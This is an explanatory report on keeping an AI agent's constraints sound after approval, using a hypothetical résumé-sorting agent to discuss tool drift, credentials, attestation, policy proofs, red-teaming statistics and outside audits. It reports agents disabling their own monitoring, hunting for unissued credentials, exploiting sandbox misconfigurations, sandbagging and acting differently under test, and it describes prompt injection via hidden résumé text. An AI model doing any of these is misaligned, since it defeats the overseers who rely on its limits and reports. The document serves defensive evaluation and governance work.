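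*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a more demanding way to assess such a model. Its tests, applied to Evo 2, include retraining the model on the kind of virus excluded from its original training data, then measuring what it can do, including whether it can predict virulence. This is a better test of a published model than its score at release, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

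Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Their results give some support to controlling the data, because when they left out only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families alone. This suggests that skill with one family depends largely on data about that family. But the models partly recovered without viral data, which is a reason not to rely on data controls alone.

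Training a model only on biology justifies lighter checks for risks outside biology, but not for biological risks. Similarly, NIH's exemption for experiments that use harmless host organisms doesn't cover DNA from the most dangerous organisms.

### Which checks narrow training could relax

| Kind of model | Checks that could be lighter | Checks that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | Tests and monitoring for unrelated abilities, such as hacking | Tests of the task itself; control over who can use the model if its subject is dangerous |
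| Fine-tuned | None because of the training alone | All the checks on the original model, and new tests of refusals and general behaviour |
| Filtered | Monitoring for misuse of the missing subject, if the supplier keeps the weights and the system has no search tool | Checks on every other subject; a new test after any retraining |
| Unlearned | Very few | Monitoring for misuse of the removed subject; tests that try to bring the knowledge back |

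Using a filtered model for the sorter would barely reduce the oversight the employer needs to provide. Knowledge of dangerous biology poses little risk in a system that can only choose a folder, and filtering it out doesn't make the sorting fairer.

A purpose-built model would let the employer skip more checks, including the tests of hacking and of refusals. An open network connection would be far less dangerous because the model couldn't use it. Hidden instructions in a résumé would have little effect, because the model would never have learned to follow instructions, although applicants could still add keywords that it associates with success. But the model would have learned only from past recruiters' choices, including any unfair ones, so the employer would need the fairness test at least as much as before.

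## How constraints weaken after approval

A safety case describes a system as it was when the case was written, and the sorter will change. Suppose five changes are made over the following year, all for sensible reasons. Recruiters are tired of juggling interview times, so an engineer connects the sorter to their calendar. Applicants complain that they never hear back, so the sorter gets permission to email them a confirmation. The "interview" folder gets crowded, so the sorter starts ranking the applications in it. The supplier replaces the model with a stronger one. Then another department builds a second agent that goes through the folders every night, invites the people in "interview" and sends rejections to the people in "reject".

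| Change | What becomes reachable | Original claim that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar connection | Reading staff appointments; creating, moving and deleting events; inviting guests | The sorter can only read applications and move them into one of five folders. |
| Permission to email | Sending any text, including other people's applications, to any address | No application can leave the employer's network through the sorter. |
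| Ranking | Putting applications in any order; reading several together | The fairness standard covers everything the sorter decides. |
| Stronger model | No new tool, but more skilful use of the calendar and email | Nobody changes the model without repeating the checks. |
| Second agent | Inviting or rejecting a person by choosing a folder | A recruiter can correct a filing before it affects the applicant. |

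The claim about the network may fail even earlier than the table suggests. A calendar invitation can carry text to an outside guest, much as an email can, so the first change may already have given the system a way to send information out.

Ranking is the change most likely to escape review, because it adds no tool, credential or connection. But the employer's fairness test covered only how the sorter assigned applications to folders. Ranking also requires the sorter to compare several applications instead of handling one at a time, so hidden text in one résumé could push other applicants down the list.

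The employer relied on the last claim in the table when it let the sorter file without approval, but nobody wrote that claim into the safety case. The department that built the second agent therefore couldn't know that the claim mattered.

Small doubts about each change add up. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of opening a route that nobody notices (an invented figure). After five changes, the chance of at least one such route is

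1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

In the earlier cost example, dropping the monitoring made sense only when the chance of a missing constraint was below about 0.12%, so a single change with a 1% risk of removing the constraint would be enough to justify keeping the monitoring.

### New integrations

An integration often adds more tools than the engineer needs. The 177,436 tools that Stein studied come from 19,388 MCP servers, an average of about nine per server, and 58% of the servers include at least one action tool. An engineer who only wants the sorter to see free interview slots may therefore also install tools that create and delete events.

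Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. These are the hardest to review because reviewers can learn little from their names about what an agent will do with them.

The supply of tools has grown even faster, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of new servers built with AI help rose from 6% to 62%. Stein detected this help from traces that coding agents leave in a project's public records, such as a label naming the agent as co-author. The method misses help that left no trace, and it counts any server with a single trace, even if the agent helped only a little. Stein warns that tool creation could outgrow human oversight as agents build more of the tools.

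These figures measure use by downloads, which Stein had for only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads count installations and don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. Each installation also counts as one use of every tool on the server, so an engineer who installs a calendar server just to read appointments adds to the count for its deletion tool. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures also cover the whole market, so the rise in action tools could come from new agents and doesn't prove that existing agents gained more access after approval.

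### Wider credentials

More direct evidence of widening access comes from Anthropic, which writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but "today that level of access is routine". This is one company's description of its own practice, without figures, though Anthropic had good reason to think carefully about such access.

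Access can also widen when people take shortcuts. The quickest way to connect the sorter to the calendar may be to use a recruiter's own login, which also opens everything else she can see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that many users of the company's coding agent take a similar shortcut, setting blanket rules that let it run whole classes of commands without asking. A programmer who wanted the agent to stop asking about one script might end up letting it run almost any program. Anthropic now suspends the broadest of these rules when a user switches on auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions.

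An agent can also gain access through credentials that people didn't mean it to use. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent that failed to log in to a service went looking for other credentials instead of asking for permission. The employer therefore has to count every credential the sorter can find as part of its access, not just the ones it was given.

An agent with broad access may be able to change its own safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The sorter should have no credential that can change its log or its permission check, even if that might be useful for maintenance.

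### Changed tools behind an unchanged name

Suppose the employer approves a calendar tool that only reads free slots, and another company hosts it. Six months later, that company adds a booking function without any action by the employer or any change to the tool's name in the sorter's configuration. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it on the inspected version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval.

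In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often servers in the public MCP registry change their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had made such a change at least once. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day. An employer that spent a week reviewing such a server could easily approve a version that was already out of date.

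Most of these changes are probably harmless. The most common was a rewritten description, which could be as minor as a corrected typo. A rewrite can still matter, because the model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor a customer's software can distinguish a move from a takeover. Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions to the model and found none. So neglect looks like a more common problem than sabotage, though the scanner would have missed disguised instructions.

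The registry doesn't record what each tool does, so Kraishan could compare only what servers advertised. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the tools themselves, using the version histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The average number of tools per server grew.

A fixed version number doesn't fully solve the problem. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onwards, seven tools responded differently, although every server still reported its original version. Later, a file tool listed different accessible directories because of a change on the computer where the researchers ran it, although the tool itself hadn't changed.

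Changed tools can also make an agent worse at its job. Liu and colleagues used AI to simulate realistic updates to 123 servers and found that task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Added and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. So an employer that deletes calendar tools it doesn't need probably loses very little performance.

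The sorter's other limits can contain some of these changes. The new booking function will fail if the sorter's calendar credential is read-only, but it will work if the engineer used the recruiter's own login.

### A stronger model

One advantage of limits on access is that a better model doesn't give the sorter a credential it lacks. If the supplier had replaced the model at the start of the year, the new one could only have chosen folders, but in this example it arrives when the sorter can already read calendars and write to strangers.

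Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

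An operator that monitors this reasoning could be worse off with the better-behaved model. Suppose harmful attempts fall by half, but the monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% (invented figures). The expected loss is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. An operator that monitors network connections would benefit from the better behaviour without this rise in the miss rate.

The sorter's fairness test can also go out of date when the model is upgraded. Gao and colleagues found different name gaps in older and newer models, so an upgrade can change who is treated unfairly, and a test of the old model wouldn't detect it.

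### Memory

None of the five changes mentions memory, but ranking requires it. To compare this week's applicants with last week's, the sorter has to keep information about the earlier ones, so an engineer might let it write notes. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what agents read at the start of a session carries over from earlier sessions. If planted text gets into that material, the agent reads it again each time it starts.

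Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of résumés. At that rate, about 30 of the sorter's 3,000 applications a year would contain it. In the original design, each could affect only its own filing, but once the sorter keeps notes, any one could influence all later rankings. If the 30 arrive at random, the first comes after about 97 applications on average, or roughly eight working days. Most of this text would probably never get into the notes, but any that did could affect rankings for months.

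Deleting the sorter's notes after each hiring round would limit the damage. It would also prevent the comparisons between rounds that the recruiters may have wanted from the ranking.

### Composition with other systems

The sorter and the second agent may each have a sound safety case. The sorter's case is that it only files applications. The second agent's case might be that it writes only to applicants whom recruiters have chosen, which was true when recruiters filled the folders. Once the two are connected, a language model rejects applicants with no recruiter involved.

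The mistake is easy to make because the second agent sees only a folder and can't tell from it who filled it. Anthropic warns that an agent receiving work from another agent may similarly trust it more than ordinary text because it came from inside the company, even if the first agent was repeating something a stranger wrote. In Claude Code, an instruction from one agent to another also appears where a user's request would, so the task looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands over the work, and checks the second agent's actions before the results go back.

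Composition can also make an existing check happen too late. If the rejection letters go out on Monday night and the recruiter still reads her sample of rejected applications on Friday, she can only count the mistakes. Her workload is the same, and a report on the employer's oversight would show no change.

### Approval without reading

The employer might respond by having the recruiter approve every email. Whether this helps depends on what she does when the request appears.

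The largest body of evidence on approval habits comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

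People's reasons for interrupting only partly support this view. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the main reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. The interruptions show that people were paying attention to the work, but they are weaker evidence that people would notice a safety problem.

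The study also covers one company's product, used mostly by programmers, who can test the results. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from users changing a setting they never liked. In data from Anthropic's other customers, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

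*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If so, a year of approvals by the recruiter doesn't show that the emails were right, and the employer shouldn't treat it as a reason to stop requiring approval.

Poor prompts are another part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 to prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

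*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much improved prompts help people judge an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

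| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the difference could be due to chance. Each session lasted only about 20 minutes, so months of fatigue can't explain the 55% figure. People approved unsafe requests largely because the prompt didn't contain what they needed to know. Real approvals may be worse, because the volunteers knew that their task was to judge requests, and unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work.

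For 3,000 emails a year, using the best prompt instead of the shortest would take the recruiter about 14 extra hours. That is manageable, but if she performed like the volunteers, she would still miss about a quarter of the unsafe emails.

Letting people set rules in advance might work better, because they can think before requests arrive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

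The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that approved every action. People in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Yan compared whole designs, so can't say exactly why the rules did worse. But the result is a warning for the employer, because "ask the recruiter" can look like a limit in a policy document even though it leaves each decision until the action comes up.

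Automated reviewers avoid the fatigue that affects human ones, but they also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. The sample of real cases is small, and Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who had asked the agent to tidy up some work hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

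### When wider access is justified

Widening access is sometimes the right decision. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of a failure, while the damage a failure could do grows with access. Refusing to use agents also means giving up more benefits as they become more useful. There is some evidence of these benefits. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells these products and used Claude to classify the sessions, so independent figures would be more convincing.

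Anthropic sometimes decides against access. In April 2026 it held back its Claude Mythos Preview model because the possible damage was too great. It still expects to release similarly capable models more widely as safeguards improve and other organisations strengthen their systems.

Even if the average risk stays the same, failures may become rarer but more damaging. Suppose better safeguards cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, while wider access raises the damage from $1 million to $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year in both cases. A large company might be indifferent between them, but a small employer could survive a $1 million loss and go bankrupt from a $10 million one.

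Anthropic also argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Hossain and colleagues' results support this argument for uninformative approval prompts, since more than half of the unsafe requests got through them. The argument is weaker for well-designed prompts used only for a small number of serious actions.

Above all, somebody needs to make the decision with the whole system in view. In the example, an engineer approved the calendar, a recruiter asked for the emails, the supplier changed the model and another department built the second agent. Nobody chose to let a language model read strangers' text, write to anyone and reject people overnight. Change control starts with an open decision and a record of which claim each change breaks, what replaces that claim and who accepts the remaining risk.

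Doing this often leads to a smaller change. Applicants wanted to know that their applications had arrived, and a confirmation doesn't require free text. The employer could let the sorter send one of four fixed letters, and only to the address on the application. The constraint would change from "no application can leave the network" to "only four fixed letters can leave, and only to the applicant", which a technician can still test. The second agent could wait a week before sending rejections, so that the recruiter can read her sample first. Applicants would hear a few days later, but some would get an interview they would otherwise have missed.

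## How to verify that a constraint holds

Suppose the employer settles for the smaller change, removing the calendar and the free-text email and letting the sorter send one of four fixed letters to the address on each application. Before the employer relaxes any checks, a technician who didn't build the sorter audits the new limits. The technician first states the limit, then lists what the sorter has, works out what it can reach, checks the running system, attacks it, monitors it, and repeats the affected steps after every change.

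### State the limit and list what could break it

Nobody can test a claim like "the sorter is secure", because no result would clearly prove it wrong. The technician writes a claim that a single counterexample would refute:

*The sorter can read applications, move them from the inbox into one of five folders, and send one of four fixed letters to the address on the application. It cannot change anything else, or send data anywhere else except to the model's supplier.*

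This gives the later steps a standard, but it doesn't show that the limit holds. The claim can also leave out a harm. It would still be true if the sorter sent one applicant 500 letters, so the employer also needs a cap on letters.

Next, the technician lists every tool, credential and network route, working from the running system rather than the design documents. The sorter has three tools, and credentials for the applicant database, the mail server and the supplier's model. The list should also include things people rarely think of as access, such as the account that installs updates and any password saved in a file on the sorter's server. It should record who authorised each credential. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented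 deployments where people can reliably do all three.

The list omits anything nobody recorded. Searching the server for saved passwords will turn up some forgotten credentials, but nobody can prove that the list is complete.

### Work out what the sorter can reach

One credential can open a system that contains another, so the technician has to follow the links. Starting from the sorter, the technician marks everything its credentials open, then everything those systems open, and continues until nothing new appears. Suppose the server still has a backup file from the time of the calendar connection:

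sorter → backup file → recruiter's login → recruiter's email → any address

The person responsible for backups and the person responsible for email might each see nothing wrong, but the whole chain makes the claim false. Deleting the file and changing the password fixes this.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two maps, one of who has passed authority to whom and one of where information comes from and where it can go. For the sorter, the second map shows a stranger's résumé reaching the model and the model's choice of letter reaching the same stranger. If only the choice among the four letters carries information, each reply carries at most two bits, so someone who submitted 100 fake applications could extract at most 25 bytes. In this design there is nothing to extract, because the sorter handles one application at a time and keeps no notes.

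Mapping can find a dangerous combination before anyone uses it, but it misses links that aren't on the list and links that exist only because of a software flaw. A map of OpenAI's test environment would probably have shown the shared library as a source of packages and not as a route to the internet.

### Prove what the access rules allow

When access rules are part of an application's ordinary code, one misplaced condition can open a gap that is hard to spot. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language from Amazon Web Services that keeps the rules separate, so that people can read them and software can analyse them. The sorter's rule for letters might look like this:

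```
permit(principal == Agent::"sorter", action == Action::"SendLetter", resource)
when { context.recipient == resource.email };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is the application, and the context contains details such as the recipient. The sorter may send a letter only to the address on the application. Cedar refuses a request unless a rule permits it, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule.

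The technician wants to prove that the sorter can never write to a different address. An analysis tool turns the rules into a logical formula that is true only for a request that the rules allow but should forbid. A program called a solver then searches for such a request. If none exists, the limit holds for every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the same method can prove that a rewritten set of rules is equivalent to the old one.

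Now suppose an engineer adds a rule that lets every member of a "recruiting tools" group write to any address. The solver finds a counterexample: if somebody puts the sorter in that group, it can write to a stranger. A second rule closes the gap:

```
forbid(principal == Agent::"sorter", action == Action::"SendLetter", resource)
unless { context.recipient == resource.email };
```

Because this rule overrides any permission, the property now holds no matter which "permit" rules engineers add later. The analysis is fast enough to run after every edit. In Cutler and colleagues' examples, encoding and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

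But Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. If an application has no email address, the "forbid" rule cannot make its comparison, so Cedar skips it and the engineer's broad permission applies. Cedar's validator catches this kind of mistake by checking the rules against a schema, which lists the kinds of users, actions and data in the software. It requires a rule to confirm that an optional detail exists before using it.

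The schema also limits what the proof covers. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that the schema fixes the vocabulary the rules can use. Suppose the mail server accepts a "copy to" address but the schema omits this field. A letter to the applicant with a copy to a stranger would satisfy the rule, and the proof would still be correct. The proof would also still be correct if some credential reached the mail server without going through Cedar. A proof can therefore replace most testing of the rules, but the technician still needs the list and the map.

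A little doubt remains about Cedar itself, because Cutler and colleagues proved important properties of a mathematical model of Cedar, then used extensive random testing to check that the real program matches it.

### Check the running system

A proof about a rules file doesn't show that the server uses that file, so the technician compares the approved rules, tools and model version with those loaded on the server. Then, from the sorter's own server, the technician tries to contact an outside computer, delete a test application and send a letter to a second address.

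Attempting such a connection would very likely have revealed the open internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. After those incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox.

A live check shows the state of one system at one time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn about "configuration drift", where an auditor's conclusion goes out of date because somebody changed a filter, a tool or a setting. The auditor may also have tested a trial version that never matched the one customers use. As one remedy, they describe a statistical signature that helps confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. The employer could do a rough version of this by running the same 200 invented applications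 through the sorter every week. A sudden shift in how the sorter files them would suggest that the supplier had changed the model.

### What attestation can and cannot prove

Attestation offers stronger evidence of what is running. When a computer starts, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the software the computer loads. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. The chip uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign both the fingerprint and a random number from the person checking, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The checker then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

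One weak point in the sorter's safety case is that the supplier may update the model without notice. If the supplier offered attestation for its servers, the employer could confirm that the model reading today's applications is the one that passed the fairness test.

But an approved version can still be unfair or insecure, and attestation would faithfully confirm that this flawed version is running. It also leaves several other gaps:

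- It covers only what the chip measured. The database permissions and the network rules may be on other machines.
- A fingerprint from startup doesn't show what happened afterwards, for example if an attacker took over the running program.
- It says nothing about other computers. A company could attest one server and run a different version on the next.
- It relies on the chip, its manufacturer and the secrecy of the key.

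These gaps matter more when the checker doesn't trust the company. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for their highest level of audit, alongside tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. They considered that level infeasible in January 2026. In an early trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, protected areas on Nvidia chips let both sides of an evaluation keep their material private, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

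### Attack the limits

The technician first sends forbidden requests straight to the permission check, bypassing the model. The check is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request, so sending many different requests is more useful than repeating one 3,000 times. The technician then gives the whole system résumés containing hidden instructions, to see what the model attempts and whether the limits still hold.

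Agents that run their own code need a harder test. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, by analysing the configuration and then actually trying to get out. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. (Without those precautions, the test could cause the escape it is meant to prevent.)

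Anthropic also changed how the tests should work. Partners have to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. Partners should also phrase boundaries as instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than as claims that may be false, such as that there is no internet.

A successful attack proves that there is a hole. A failed one is worth only as much as the range of attacks behind it. In the earlier cost example, the employer thought there was a 5% chance that the constraint was absent. Suppose the technician's tests would catch nine out of ten such cases. After a clean result, the chance falls to

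0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

That is a large improvement for a few days' work, but dropping the monitoring made sense only below about 0.12%. The tests would have to catch about 98% of the cases to reach that level.

### What a clean record proves

Other limits do involve chance, such as how often a model gives in to hidden text. Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of a breach and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest breach rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, the tester solves

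(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a breach, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

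So 3,000 trials without a breach are compatible with 1,000 breaches in a million runs. The real number may be zero, but the trials can't prove that. The sorter handles only 3,000 applications a year, so the same record is compatible with about three breaches a year. A company that runs an agent a million times a day would need a far longer record to rule out more than about three breaches a year.

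A test of 3,000 runs can easily miss rare failures. About one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched were part of its first three incidents. If those runs had been scattered at random, a test of that size would have had an 88% chance of finding none of them.

### When the trials are not independent

Anthropic's six runs were clustered in three incidents. Runs that share a server, a network rule or a model tend to fail together, so a thousand of them give much less information than a thousand independent trials.

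Statisticians often correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If the trials come in batches of *m*, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly the results within a batch go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always, then

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose the 3,000 trials come from 30 server configurations with 100 trials each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of trials is 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%. If ρ is 1, the effective number is 30. If all 3,000 trials use the same configuration, the tester can't estimate how often other configurations fail, even by running more trials on that one.

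The correction doesn't help against an attacker who adapts. A bound measured on ordinary résumés applies only to ordinary résumés, and an attacker will keep rewriting a résumé until one version works, then send that one. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the CaMeL comparison, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate, but only for similar attacks.

Agents can adapt as well. An agent that keeps notes may start its hundredth attempt with everything it learned from the first 99, and OpenAI's agents passed such lessons to one another. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The trials then measure its behaviour under observation, and adding more of them makes that measurement more precise without showing how the model behaves outside tests.

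The employer should treat the 3/*n* bound as the most that a clean record can show. It learns more for the same money by varying the trials, with several servers, several model versions and testers who don't share their methods, than by running the same test for longer.

### Test whether a claimed inability is real

If the employer wanted to skip testing the model's hacking skill on the grounds that the model can't hack, it would have to show that the model really can't. A test score proves only that the model can do at least that well. A low score may reflect a lack of skill, poor tools, a badly worded question or a model that isn't using its full ability.

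Evaluators use elicitation to test these explanations: they give the model suitable tools and better instructions, and let it try many times. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Evaluators can also train the model on the task, since somebody else might.

Verifying a constraint takes more access than an ordinary customer has. Brundage and colleagues warn that a short audit through a supplier's public interface can miss capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. To estimate the worst case, they want auditors to test versions of the model without safety guardrails and, in some audits, to modify the model.

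Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to rule out. Evaluators can train the model on correct answers and see how quickly it improves. A model that already has the skill should improve after a few examples, while one that lacks it should usually need many more. Evaluators can also compare versions from different stages of training to see whether the score drops once the model can recognise a test. Or they can study the model's internal activity for signs that it knows an answer it didn't give. Each method can give misleading results. The training examples may teach the model a skill it lacked, and nobody can yet read a model's internal activity reliably enough to tell whether it is sandbagging.

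Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the reasons why testing only the final version of a model is insufficient.

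The sorter's employer can mostly avoid the problem by relying on access limits instead.

### Monitor the limits and test the alarm

The sorter's monitor should alert someone if the permission check refuses a request, if the server contacts an unexpected address, or if a letter goes to an address that isn't on the application. Unlike the earlier steps, monitoring observes real attempts. It will miss harm that looks like normal work, such as an unfair filing. It can prevent harm only if it can stop an action or somebody responds in time.

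A monitor that never raises an alert may be broken. To test it, the technician can send a forbidden but harmless request once a week and check that the alert reaches a person.

After its incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By the end of August 2026 it had added others. A classifier now looks for models that aggressively probe their environment, try to escape or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must now monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during a test, and end any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic paused its own cybersecurity tests briefly, and its partners' tests for longer, while it introduced these measures.

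Anthropic also searched records of its recent internal tests. In those run inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none of these compromised systems outside the sandbox. So the mistake that exposed real companies in July wasn't the only one, and checking configurations before each run is likely to find more.

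The layers also depend on people. In a separate programme to find flawed training environments, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Repeat the right steps after each change

Rerunning the whole audit after every small edit would take more work than the lighter oversight saves. The employer can instead decide in advance which audit steps each kind of change affects, and rerun only those.

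| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| An access rule | The proof, then the live check |
| A server or network rule | The map, the live check and attempts to connect outside |
| A tool, or the description of a tool | Everything from the list onwards |
| The model | The attacks with hostile résumés, and the fairness test |
| Another system starts to read the folders | The map, and the safety case of both systems |

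This catches only changes that somebody notices, so software should compare the tools' descriptions and addresses with the approved ones every day. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when an assumption fails. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with continuous automated checks of things that change fast.

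### Who checks the developer?

The technician works for the employer that wants to save money, so even a careful audit may look lenient to a rejected applicant. Someone from another department may be independent enough to audit a small system. Developers of the most advanced models face much stronger pressure to release them. Some now let outsiders examine their models, and a few laws will require audits.

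Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Syzov's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026), quotes the terms in more detail. Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about its conditions.

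| Assessor | Team or length | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact some kinds of information, such as customer data and model designs |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and has to confirm anything that rests only on talks with staff |
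| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR writes that, for this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms limited redactions to narrow categories. METR was allowed to disclose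 that it had left evidence out and which conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know which conclusions rest on missing evidence, but they can't check that evidence themselves.

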